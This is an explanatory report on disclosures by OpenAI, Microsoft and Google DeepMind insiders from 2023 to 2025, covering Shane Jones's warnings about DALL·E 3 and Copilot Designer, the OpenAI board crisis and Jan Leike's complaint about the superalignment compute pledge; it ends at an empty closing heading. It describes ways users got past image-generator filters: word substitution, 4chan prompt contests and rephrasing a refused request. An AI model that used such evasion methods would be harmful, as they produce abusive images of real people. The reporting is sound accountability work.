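# Public disclosures by AI company employees, 2023 to 2025, and what they revealed

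## The companies, the insiders and what counts as a concealed incident

Between December 2023 and the end of 2025, current and former employees of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind made or leaked statements about how their companies handled AI risks. Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, wrote letters about image generators. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and gave his reasons in public posts. Anonymous complainants wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's staff contracts. Thirteen people signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public, and one of them, William Saunders, later testified to the Senate. Former OpenAI directors also gave their own accounts.

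The people who made these disclosures were all insiders, meaning current or former employees or directors who speak from knowledge gained inside the company. Revealing a particular event that a company kept quiet is very different from giving an opinion that its safety work is too thin. The main question about the disclosures is whether any of them revealed a concealed event or whether they only raised concerns about process.

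A frontier AI company builds general-purpose models at or near the limit of what such systems can currently do, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all did in this period. Outsiders can use the finished products but see little of what comes before release, such as test results, objections in review and known weak points. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) based its case on this gap. It said that the companies knew a great deal that was not public about what their systems could do and how well their protective measures worked, and that they had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signatories were campaigning for a change, so their description is not neutral, but few people outside a company see its internal tests unless it chooses to publish them.

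### OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023

Microsoft appears in this report mainly as a deployer, a company that puts models into products. In a policy statement of 26 October 2023, prepared for a British government summit on AI safety, Microsoft (2023) called itself both a developer and a deployer and said it worked closely with OpenAI on frontier models. OpenAI developed its new models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft then built them into products such as Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-4. *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) described OpenAI's technology as central to Microsoft's AI products. A fault in an OpenAI model could therefore reach the public under Microsoft's name, and a Microsoft engineer could find it without having helped build the model.

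OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a commercial company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing. OpenAI (2019) called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, which was 100 times their stake for the first round of investors, and anything beyond the limit belonged to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their money as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

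Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) describe OpenAI's legal structure in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. The nonprofit owned a small management company, which ran both the partnership in which outside investors and staff held their shares and a further subsidiary. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of that subsidiary but had no say over who led it. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without any investor's consent, as Confino (2023) explained at the time in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

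The directors' legal duties ran to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose. Aprill and colleagues point out that even a careful structure is useless if the directors do not carry out those duties, and directors can hardly supervise a chief executive on matters that nobody reports to them. This is why so much of the later argument is about what the board knew. (OpenAI changed the arrangement on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the commercial company, in which it holds 26 per cent and Microsoft roughly 27.)

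The Deployment Safety Board was a joint panel of Microsoft and OpenAI, separate from either company's board of directors. Microsoft dates the panel's procedures to 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go to the panel before its first release or its use in a further product. For each review, staff prepared a file recording how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations where they thought these appropriate. The panel reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then ran a second review of its own on the finished product. All this is Microsoft's description of its own safeguards, but because it includes a rule that certain releases must go through the panel, outsiders can ask whether a given release was reviewed first.

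OpenAI announced its superalignment team on 5 July 2023, with its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike as leaders. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the team's task was to solve it for future systems far more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a deadline of four years and pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and then use vast computing power to multiply its work. To do this, the team would use AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

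About 25 people remained on OpenAI's superalignment team when the company dissolved it in May 2024 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Other groups at OpenAI worked on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. So the team's members were well placed to know what resources their own research received, but probably less well placed to know whether a particular product had passed its safety checks.

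OpenAI's internal affairs became a public matter in November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on the 17th. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. The remaining directors were Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Greg Brockman, the president, lost the chairmanship. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs. Late on 21 November the company announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return (PBS, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, 2023), and he formally resumed the post on 29 November. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, with a non-voting observer from Microsoft.

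That board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of worries about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the old board's statement, including the phrase about candour, accurately described that board's reasons. These findings are compatible, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he leaves out, whatever the subject. But they do not establish whether anyone had kept a particular safety event from the directors.

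### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that tells nurses how to dilute medicines, and its own rules require a dosing test before every update. A former employee goes to the press. She might say one of four things.

- An incident is a datable event in which a system or company caused harm, suffered a breach, or skipped a required safety check. In this version she says that on 3 March the company released an update without running the dosing test.
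- A standing weakness is a lasting condition, such as a security hole, that could allow harm but is not itself an event. Here she says that the release software accepts an update with no test result attached, though as far as she knows nobody has ever taken advantage of this.
- A practice is something that a company does repeatedly. She says that every tester must sign a contract that forbids any mention of failed tests.
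- A process concern is a judgement that a company's reviews, resources or culture are inadequate, with no particular event named. She says that managers care more about launch dates than about doses and that the testing team is too small.

All four could be true of the same company in the same month, and the process concern might well matter most to patients. They are worth separating because they need different evidence. A release log would settle the claim about 3 March, an engineer could demonstrate the gap in the software, and a copy of the contract would prove the practice. No single document is likely to settle whether a team is too small, and honest colleagues may disagree about it.

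The borders between these categories are not always sharp. A weakness leads to an incident once somebody exploits it, and a habit of skipping tests counts as a series of incidents once the dates are known. The Sun Journal reported a borderline case involving GPT-4 Omni, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Three anonymous people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new testing procedure to meet the launch date. The release has a date, but the complaint is that a test was rushed, not skipped, so it seems better to class it as a process concern about a particular launch.

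A check counts as required if the company's own rules or public promises called for it, even if the law did not. Counting only breaches of the law as incidents would leave almost nothing to find. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned its signatories were not yet regulated.

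A second, stronger objection is that many insiders had signed non-disclosure agreements, contracts that forbid them to share confidential information. These contracts cover the details that turn a concern into an incident, such as the date, the system and the missing approval. Outsiders cannot tell whether someone who gives a general warning knows of no incident or knows of one and cannot describe it. The absence of a named incident in a disclosure is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

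### Three questions for every disclosure

Three questions apply to each disclosure: what happened and when, who knew and whom they kept it from, and who has confirmed it since.

The first question sorts the statement into one of the four kinds. The third is about the strength of the evidence. An admission by the company or an authentic document is stronger evidence than agreement from a second insider, whose account is stronger if he learned of the matter independently. A company's denial counts for something, but readers have to check exactly what it denies. Anonymity makes confirmation harder because readers cannot check what position the speaker held, but it is not in itself a sign of bad faith. The people who spoke to Kahn said they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (company shares an employee has already earned), or both.

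An incident counts as concealed here if people inside the company knew of it and withheld it from someone with a claim to know. OpenAI's directors had a strong claim because they were legally responsible for the company. If executives knew that a safety check had been skipped and did not tell the directors, the oversight that OpenAI had promised investors, staff and the public was not working. Evidence of this kind of concealment comes from directors' statements, board minutes and executives' messages to the board.

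The public's claim to be told about an incident is weaker and more open to dispute, because companies may lawfully keep much private and publishing an unrepaired security hole can do harm. The claim is strongest where the company has made a public promise. OpenAI, for instance, had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously, so it could reasonably be expected to admit any failure to do so. A regulator's claim depends on its remit, which is securities for the SEC and consumer protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

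Either kind of concealment can occur without the other. In the invented case, the company might tell its directors about 3 March at once and agree with them to say nothing to the hospitals. Conversely, Toner has said that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, as Fortune (2024) reported. If so, executives had not told the directors about a product that the public could already use. A launch is not an incident, however, so the example shows only that concealment from the board does not prove concealment from the public. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the reporter Keach Hagey, includes a claim more closely related to safety, that Altman told the board the joint panel with Microsoft had approved more GPT-4 features than it had.

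### The disclosures in order of date

- December 2023 to March 2024: Shane Jones of Microsoft writes letters about the image generators DALL·E 3 and Copilot Designer. Named.
- 17 May 2024: Jan Leike explains his resignation from OpenAI in posts on X. Named.
- May 2024: Vox reports the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, speaks to the outlet by name.
- 21 May 2024: Kahn reports on the superalignment team's computing power, from half a dozen people. Anonymous.
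- 22 May 2024: Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announces her departure from OpenAI with criticism of the company. Named.
- 28 May 2024: Helen Toner, a former director, describes what the board was up against in 2023. Named.
- 4 June 2024: thirteen current and former employees publish the right-to-warn letter. Seven named, six anonymous.
- June 2024: Kokotajlo describes a test of GPT-4 in India. Named.
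- July 2024: a press report describes an intrusion at OpenAI in 2023. Anonymous.
- July 2024: the complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts becomes public. Anonymous.
- July 2024: three people describe hurried testing of GPT-4 Omni. Anonymous.
- 26 August 2024: Fortune (2024) publishes an interview with Kokotajlo about departures among OpenAI's safety researchers. Named.
- 17 September 2024: William Saunders testifies to a Senate subcommittee, alongside Toner, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, at the hearing listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024). Named.
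- 2025: Hagey's book and a series of court filings add accounts from directors and former staff. Some named, some anonymous.

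## Shane Jones's letters about DALL·E 3 and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, the first insider to go public in this period, was a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft who had worked there for about six years. Between December 2023 and March 2024 he wrote to OpenAI's board, members of Congress, the attorney general of Washington State, his colleagues, the FTC and a committee of Microsoft's board. His letter to the committee, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), has the others attached.

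Jones's complaint concerned two products. DALL·E 3 is an OpenAI model that generates images from written prompts. Copilot Designer was Microsoft's image generator, which the company had introduced in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator. It ran on DALL·E 3 by the time Jones tested it. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024) dates the start of his tests to November 2023.

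Jones tested both products as a volunteer in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). He had not helped to build either one. This kind of testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, is called red teaming. Microsoft told the press that it had dedicated red teams and that Jones belonged to none of them, as Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws* (2024) reported. Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* called him a red teamer for Copilot, which makes his role sound more official than it was.

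Jones knew roughly what any persistent user could have found out about the images. He told CNBC that the results gave him an insight into what the training data "probably" was, but he was guessing from the outside. His inside knowledge was of how Microsoft received his reports, what its managers told him, and what its legal department wanted him to do.

### The guardrail bypass

OpenAI released DALL·E 3 with several layers of protection, which it described in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The company had filtered the most explicit pictures out of the training data. Automatic checks and lists of blocked words screened each request, and ChatGPT could refuse a request or rewrite it before passing it to the model. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) examined the finished picture and could withhold it. OpenAI noted that the protections sometimes differed between ChatGPT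 and the API, the interface for outside software, so their users could get different results.

Around the start of December 2023, Jones found a way past some of these guardrails. His letters do not describe the technique. He reported it to his leadership team on 1 December and was told to file it in Microsoft's internal system for security incidents as well. The person handling the report replied the same day that the system monitored threats to Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts, that this report did not seem to affect either, and that he should try OpenAI's website, then closed the case. Jones later gave the reply to the press. He sent the details to OpenAI through its website on 9 December and heard nothing back, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt*.

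Both companies later denied Jones's central claim that the bypass worked. Microsoft said it had investigated and confirmed that his techniques did not get past the safety filters in any of its image generation products. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Both companies had the technique to test, but neither published its test or said when it took place. Outsiders could not repeat the test because Jones left the technique out of his letters.

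The two sides may have meant different things. Jones wrote that he could get past some of the guardrails. In a system with several layers, a request can pass an early check and still be blocked by the last one, and a company could then fairly say that its system had worked. But Jones also wrote that the bypass let a user create disturbing, violent images, which suggests that the system did produce finished pictures. On 14 December he said that the bypass still worked that morning. The only evidence on this point is still his account and the companies' accounts.

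If Jones was right, the bypass was a specific, ongoing weakness that the companies had not made public. They had the usual reason not to disclose an unfixed flaw, which is that others could exploit it, but the general type of problem was already public. OpenAI had written in its system card that testers of early versions could get unwanted pictures by replacing forbidden words with harmless ones, and that this showed the weakness of checking requests alone.

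### The letter of 14 December and its deletion

After five days without an answer from OpenAI, Jones published an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He addressed it to the three directors who had taken over after Altman's return (Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo) and to Microsoft, the board's observer. He asked them to suspend DALL·E 3 immediately, in OpenAI's own products and through the API.

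Most of the letter was about the model itself. While looking into the bypass, Jones had concluded that DALL·E 3 could produce violent and disturbing pictures that might harm children and people who had lived through shootings, domestic violence or hate crimes. He thought that adding filters to a dangerous model after training was not enough. He said OpenAI should review the whole process, starting with the removal of harmful material from the training data, and would probably have to retrain the model.

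OpenAI had already explained the drawback of this remedy. For DALL·E 3, it had loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and relied more on narrow ones, aimed at things such as graphic sexual content. One reason was that the images caught by the sexual filters disproportionately showed women, so strict filtering made the model worse at depicting women in general. Jones was objecting to a choice that OpenAI had described publicly two months earlier, though he may still have been right that the balance was wrong.

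Jones told Microsoft about the post himself. Soon afterwards, his manager told him that the legal department demanded that he delete the post immediately and would email its reasons later. He reluctantly deleted it, apparently on the same day. Jones wrote that the explanation never came, although he asked for it repeatedly over the next month, and that the legal department never spoke to him directly.

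Jones is the only public source for this demand, which his manager relayed to him. He did offer to show Microsoft's board committee the documents he had shown to Senate staff, which someone who had invented the episode would be unlikely to do. Microsoft did not contradict him in its published replies. The company said it had recommended its internal channels so that it could test his concerns "before escalating it publicly". This explains why Microsoft might have wanted the post taken down, but it does not confirm that its lawyers gave the order.

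The reply is also hard to reconcile with what happened on 1 December, when Jones used an internal channel and the case was closed within a day. Microsoft later updated its statement to say that it had encouraged him to use OpenAI's reporting channels because his report concerned an OpenAI product, and Jones agrees on that point.

It is less clear whether the deletion kept anything from OpenAI's directors. Jones wrote in March that he still did not know if Microsoft had passed his letter on to them. Microsoft said that one of its senior product leaders had shared his feedback with OpenAI, but that does not mean the board received it. Jones did not say whether he had tried to reach the three directors another way. The deletion did remove the letter from public view for more than six weeks, until GeekWire published its text with his next one.

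The demand that Jones delete a letter is closer to an act of concealment than to a concealed incident. It does not fit the definition of an incident, because it caused no direct harm, breached no system and skipped no required safety check. But it was a single instruction to one employee on a particular day, unlike the contracts that OpenAI had its departing staff sign, and it removed a safety warning from public view. Nobody outside the two companies would have known the reason if Jones had not spoken.

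### The Taylor Swift images and the letter of 30 January

In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake pictures of Taylor Swift spread widely on X. The news site 404 Media traced them to the forum 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft's Designer to make such pictures of celebrities. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that Microsoft then added protections. Researchers at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that 4chan users had for weeks been holding daily contests to find words that would get past the filters of popular image generators. Their targets included Designer and DALL·E, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*.

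On 30 January, Jones wrote to Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and Attorney General Bob Ferguson. He told them about the bypass and the deleted letter, and said the Swift pictures were an example of the abuse he had worried about. He wrote that Microsoft had known about the vulnerabilities and the potential for abuse. He asked the officials to look into the companies' practices. He also wanted the government to create a system for reporting and tracking AI risks that would protect employees from retaliation. Legislators later took up this idea. In February he met staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

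The Swift pictures are the clearest incident in the story because they harmed a real person at a known time. Journalists and outside researchers brought them to light, and Jones added the claim that Microsoft had been warned. His December reports support this claim in a general way, because in them he told the company that people could get round the guardrails of a DALL·E 3 product to make harmful pictures. He did not claim that the people on Telegram had used his technique, and nobody has shown that they did.

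Even the link to Designer is uncertain. According to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its tool made the pictures, though it strengthened the safeguards. 404 Media's reporting shows that people in the group used Designer for this purpose, and Microsoft's changes suggest that it took the reports seriously, but neither identifies the tool behind a particular picture.

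### Sexualised pictures and what OpenAI had disclosed

On 14 February, Jones published a long post on an internal Microsoft channel for communicating with senior leaders. By his count, it received more than 70,000 views. He called for the temporary removal of Copilot Designer from public use and quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had said "we have to act" in an interview about the Swift pictures.

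In his best-known example, Jones typed only the words "car accident", and Copilot Designer produced a picture of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. Other attempts produced women in lingerie sitting on the bonnet or walking past. He also reported that the prompt "pro choice" produced alarming pictures, and that a request for teenagers playing a game of assassins produced what he called endless photorealistic pictures of children with assault rifles. However, he wrote that Copilot Designer did "a pretty good job" of detecting pictures of widespread gun violence and blood.

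The car accident prompt matters more than the rest because the user had asked for nothing sexual, yet the picture included a half-dressed woman. That is much harder to defend as a response to the request than a picture of children with rifles made for a user who asked for one. People will disagree about whether a company should refuse the rifle request. Axios remarked that some of the pictures, such as those of underage drinking at a party, seemed less dangerous than others and resembled material found on most social networks.

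In a system card dated 3 October 2023, OpenAI wrote that innocent prompts, such as a request for someone enjoying a picnic in the park, could occasionally lead an early version of DALL·E 3 to generate suggestive pictures, particularly of women. Jones quoted this passage in his internal post and again in his letters to the board and the FTC, as proof that OpenAI and Microsoft had known of the problem before the release.

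The quotation is accurate, but it describes the early version, and Jones's letters omit OpenAI's claim that it had nearly fixed the problem by launch. OpenAI had changed the system so that when the classifier detected a suggestive picture, it ran the prompt again and steered the model away from whatever had triggered the classifier. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke the fault, the rate fell to 0.7 per cent in the version that OpenAI launched.

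OpenAI's figure probably doesn't refute Jones's argument, because it came from OpenAI's tests of its own system, and the card gave no figure for Microsoft's product. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems he saw in Copilot Designer, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*. A fault that OpenAI had mostly suppressed in ChatGPT could well have reappeared in a product with different protections. Jones sent the board committee an archive of more than 200 pictures, but he did not say how many prompts he had tried to get them. The archive therefore shows that the fault existed in Microsoft's product, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

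CNBC reproduced the results of Jones's tests, according to SiliconANGLE. The pictures it confirmed for "pro-choice" included a demon about to eat an infant and Darth Vader beside mutated infants, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech*. The Tom's Hardware opinion piece *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* reported a test that Jones had not mentioned, in which the words "Jewish boss" repeatedly produced antisemitic stereotypes. Its writer had published similar findings about several image generators in January.

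These tests make Jones's account of the pictures very credible, but they also show that this part of it was hardly secret, since any user with a suitable prompt could see the same thing. There were earlier public signs too. OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023), a November entry in its register of AI incidents, recorded that Microsoft's tool had produced offensive and infringing pictures and that the company had blocked certain terms in response. In late December the artist Josh McDuffie publicly demonstrated a bypass of his own. The Decoder reported that he had been writing to Microsoft about it for weeks without an answer.

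### The letters of 6 March

By March, Jones had narrowed his complaint to how Microsoft presented Copilot Designer to the public. The product carried no prominent warning about the faults that OpenAI had described in the system card. Its Android app was rated "E for Everyone", and Microsoft had just run a Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot with the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." Jones wrote to FTC chair Lina Khan that he had urged Microsoft for three months to withdraw the product. When the company refused, he had suggested adding warnings and changing the rating to "Mature 17+", but it had not made those changes either.

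Jones asked the FTC to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers, about the risks and to work with companies on clearer disclosure. He did not ask for a penalty. CNN's *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive* reported that he also posted this letter on LinkedIn.

The argument about warnings seems to be the strongest part of the case about the pictures. The FTC is responsible for consumer protection, and a parent choosing an app for a child is unlikely to have read about the flaw in a technical document on OpenAI's website. But OpenAI had published the flaw, so it would be a stretch to call it concealed. Jones's statement that Microsoft was "well aware" of the problems internally rested mainly on his own reports and on the published card. He produced no internal document in which managers discussed the risk and decided to hide it.

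Jones sent his second letter of that day to the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board, chaired by Penny Pritzker. He requested three independent inquiries. The first would determine whether Microsoft's legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by demanding the deletion of his December letter. The other two would examine the decision to keep marketing AI products without disclosing their known risks, and how Microsoft handled reports of AI problems.

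As an employee, Jones could describe Microsoft's internal process for reporting concerns about AI. Employees were supposed to email the Office of Responsible AI, the unit in charge of Microsoft's AI principles. Their emails went to five people. Employees received no tracking number, there was no known deadline for a reply, and the address did not appear to be monitored around the clock. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told Jones that the office did not forward reports about the product to the leader's team. By contrast, Jones considered Microsoft's system for reporting cyber security threats excellent, but his report on 1 December was rejected there because a fault in a partner's image model was not a threat to Microsoft's network.

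Some of Jones's criticism is about process, such as his judgement that the procedures were "confusing, inconsistent, and immature". The rest describes an ongoing weakness that Microsoft could easily have checked, because it knows how many people read the address and whether it assigns numbers to reports. Microsoft repeated to the press that it had robust internal reporting channels, but addressed neither point. McDuffie's unanswered messages give Jones some outside support, though McDuffie was a member of the public and may have written to a different part of the company.

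Jones's evidence was about what happened to a warning after Copilot Designer's release. He did not accuse Microsoft of releasing the product without a required review. In his December letter he complained that the content filters were "not rigorously tested", but he named no test that the companies had promised and then skipped. He did not mention in his letters Microsoft's joint panel with OpenAI, which was meant to approve major releases in advance.

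### What Microsoft and the FTC did next

Microsoft thanked Jones for his effort in testing its technology and repeated that he should use its internal channels. In its statements to the press that week, the company did not say whether the board committee would open any of the inquiries he wanted. Microsoft kept Copilot Designer available, although Jones had pointed out that Google had stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after complaints in February about historically inaccurate images.

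The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter. Axios reported that the agency's director of public affairs, Douglas Farrar, had no comment on the contents. The FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence is not evidence that it ignored the letter, but there is no public sign from those weeks that it took action.

By 8 March, two days after Jones's letters, Copilot was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (a slang term for cannabis), according to The Decoder. It also blocked requests for images of teenagers or children playing assassins with rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Microsoft told CNBC that it was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls to strengthen its filters. It did not credit Jones, but his letters, or CNBC's report on them, very likely prompted the change, because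 the blocked prompts closely matched his examples.

Microsoft's blocks were narrow. CNBC could still get pictures of car accidents with pools of blood and mutilated faces. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*, when CNBC asked for an "automobile accident", it got women in revealing, lacy clothing sitting on wrecked cars. The Windows Central writer tried the same two words and was refused, then rephrased them as a polite question and got several pictures, none with women dressed that way. Microsoft had blocked some of the requests that Jones had publicized, but at least some users could still run into the fault he considered most serious.

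## Jan Leike's resignation statement and the computing power promised to safety research

Jan Leike left OpenAI in the same week as Ilya Sutskever, with whom he led the superalignment team. On 17 May 2024 he explained why in a series of posts on X. He thought OpenAI was neglecting the research he had run. His posts are mostly opinion, but they include a complaint about computing power that outsiders could compare with what the company had publicly promised for safety research.

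### Leike's posts, claim by claim

Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point, as Fortune (2024) reported that day. He would have known firsthand whether this was true, but he did not say which decisions they disagreed about or who disagreed with him.

Leike also wrote that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, which made its research increasingly hard to do. Compute means computing power, in this case mostly time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Leike gave no amounts and did not say who had turned the team down, but OpenAI could have settled the matter with its own budget records.

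In his best-known sentence, Leike wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...". This judgement is a process concern, because he did not name a product that OpenAI had rushed or a review that it had skipped. His worry that OpenAI was not on course to solve the problems ahead of it is also a process concern. He called building smarter-than-human machines inherently dangerous, which was consistent with OpenAI's own 2023 statement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

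In the rest of his statement, Leike recommended that OpenAI spend much more of its effort on preparing for the next generations of models, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). His list of neglected subjects began with security and included monitoring, alignment, confidentiality and the effects of AI on society, but he did not report a security breach.

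Leike was well placed to know how much computing power his team had. He was OpenAI's head of alignment, and from November 2023 he seems to have led the team alone. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement and had no part in directing the research, according to the people who spoke to Kahn. Leike probably had less direct knowledge of the company's products, but he had already complained about its priorities in private. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, he emailed members of OpenAI's board that the company put products and revenue first, AI capabilities second and safety third.

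Leike's posts do not mention the 20 per cent pledge, even though the announcement in which OpenAI made it lists only him and Sutskever as authors. Some later coverage, such as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, reported that Leike had accused the company of not keeping its commitment, but he had written only that his team was sometimes short of computing power. He has not explained why he left the pledge out. He may have owed the company confidentiality about its budgets, as departing executives normally do, and he may also have thought the pledge too vague to argue over.

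### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI stated the pledge twice when it announced the team. It said in the opening lines that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and further down that it would dedicate the same 20 per cent "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI added that the new team was its main bet, but that it expected many teams to contribute.

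OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023. That is a much smaller commitment than a fifth of whatever it would have later, and the difference grows as the company does. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026) gives the company's computing power in gigawatts, a measure of the electricity that its computers can draw. Suppose her figure for 2023 was everything OpenAI had secured by that July.

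| Year | OpenAI's total | A fifth of the 2023 total | Share of that year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 0.04 GW | 20% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 0.04 GW | 6.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 0.04 GW | 2.1% |

OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while devoting only about 2 per cent of its computing power to the problem by 2025. A fifth of the 2025 total would have been 0.38 gigawatts, more than nine times that amount.

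The real decline would be steeper, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year once these improvements are counted. At that rate, the promised amount would fall to 5 per cent of the total after one year and 1.25 per cent after two. However, "secured" might include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had already contracted for all of the 0.6 gigawatts it had in 2024, the promised amount would be 0.12 gigawatts, or about 6 per cent of the 2025 total.

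The phrase "over the next four years" is harder to interpret. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent a year for three years with most of the commitment left to the fourth. In the example, 5 per cent a year comes to 0.01 gigawatts, less than 2 per cent of the company's total in 2024. If OpenAI could leave most of the commitment to the final year, nobody could show before July 2027 that it had broken the promise.

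### How much the team received

Kahn published his report four days after Leike's posts. His half a dozen sources all said that the team never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had no separate reserve and drew its share from the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

Researchers who needed more computing power between budgets could request what OpenAI called "flex" compute. According to Kahn's sources, the company's leaders routinely rejected the superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Kahn. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker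 AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had delayed its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five supported Leike's account and said the shortage grew worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal, and without him the team had nobody with enough influence to get it more chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The fight over Altman could explain a shortage that began in November, but one that began in July would mean that OpenAI never acted on its promise.

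In a press account published in April 2026, four anonymous people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that its actual resources were between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. The account gives no date for the measurement. The estimate is a share of the company's compute, whereas the pledge was a share of the amount secured by July 2023. Comparing the 1 or 2 per cent directly with the pledged 20 per cent therefore exaggerates the gap, unless the estimate dates from the team's first months.

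If the four people meant 1 to 2 per cent of the 2024 total, then by Friar's figures, that would be roughly 0.006 to 0.012 gigawatts, or 3 to 6 per cent of the 2023 total. This is far below 20 per cent, as Kahn's sources had said. But it is close to what the team could have expected if the pledge meant 5 per cent a year, so the estimate does not prove a breach under every reading.

Poor chips may have made the shortage worse. A researcher said most of the team's computing power came from OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was keeping better hardware for work that earned money. OpenAI disputes this, though it is unclear whether its denial also covers the percentages.

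According to the same account, Leike complained to Murati about the missing computing power, and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the reporters that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". This remark suggests that researchers had taken the promise seriously when they decided whether to stay, though he did not confirm the percentages in it.

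Kahn's six sources and these four may not be ten different people, because the team was small and some members may well have spoken to both sets of reporters. William Saunders, a former member, also told the Senate under his own name that the team had struggled for resources. The claim of a shortage is therefore well supported, but the exact share of computing power depends on anonymous estimates that OpenAI has not replaced with its own figure.

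### What OpenAI replied

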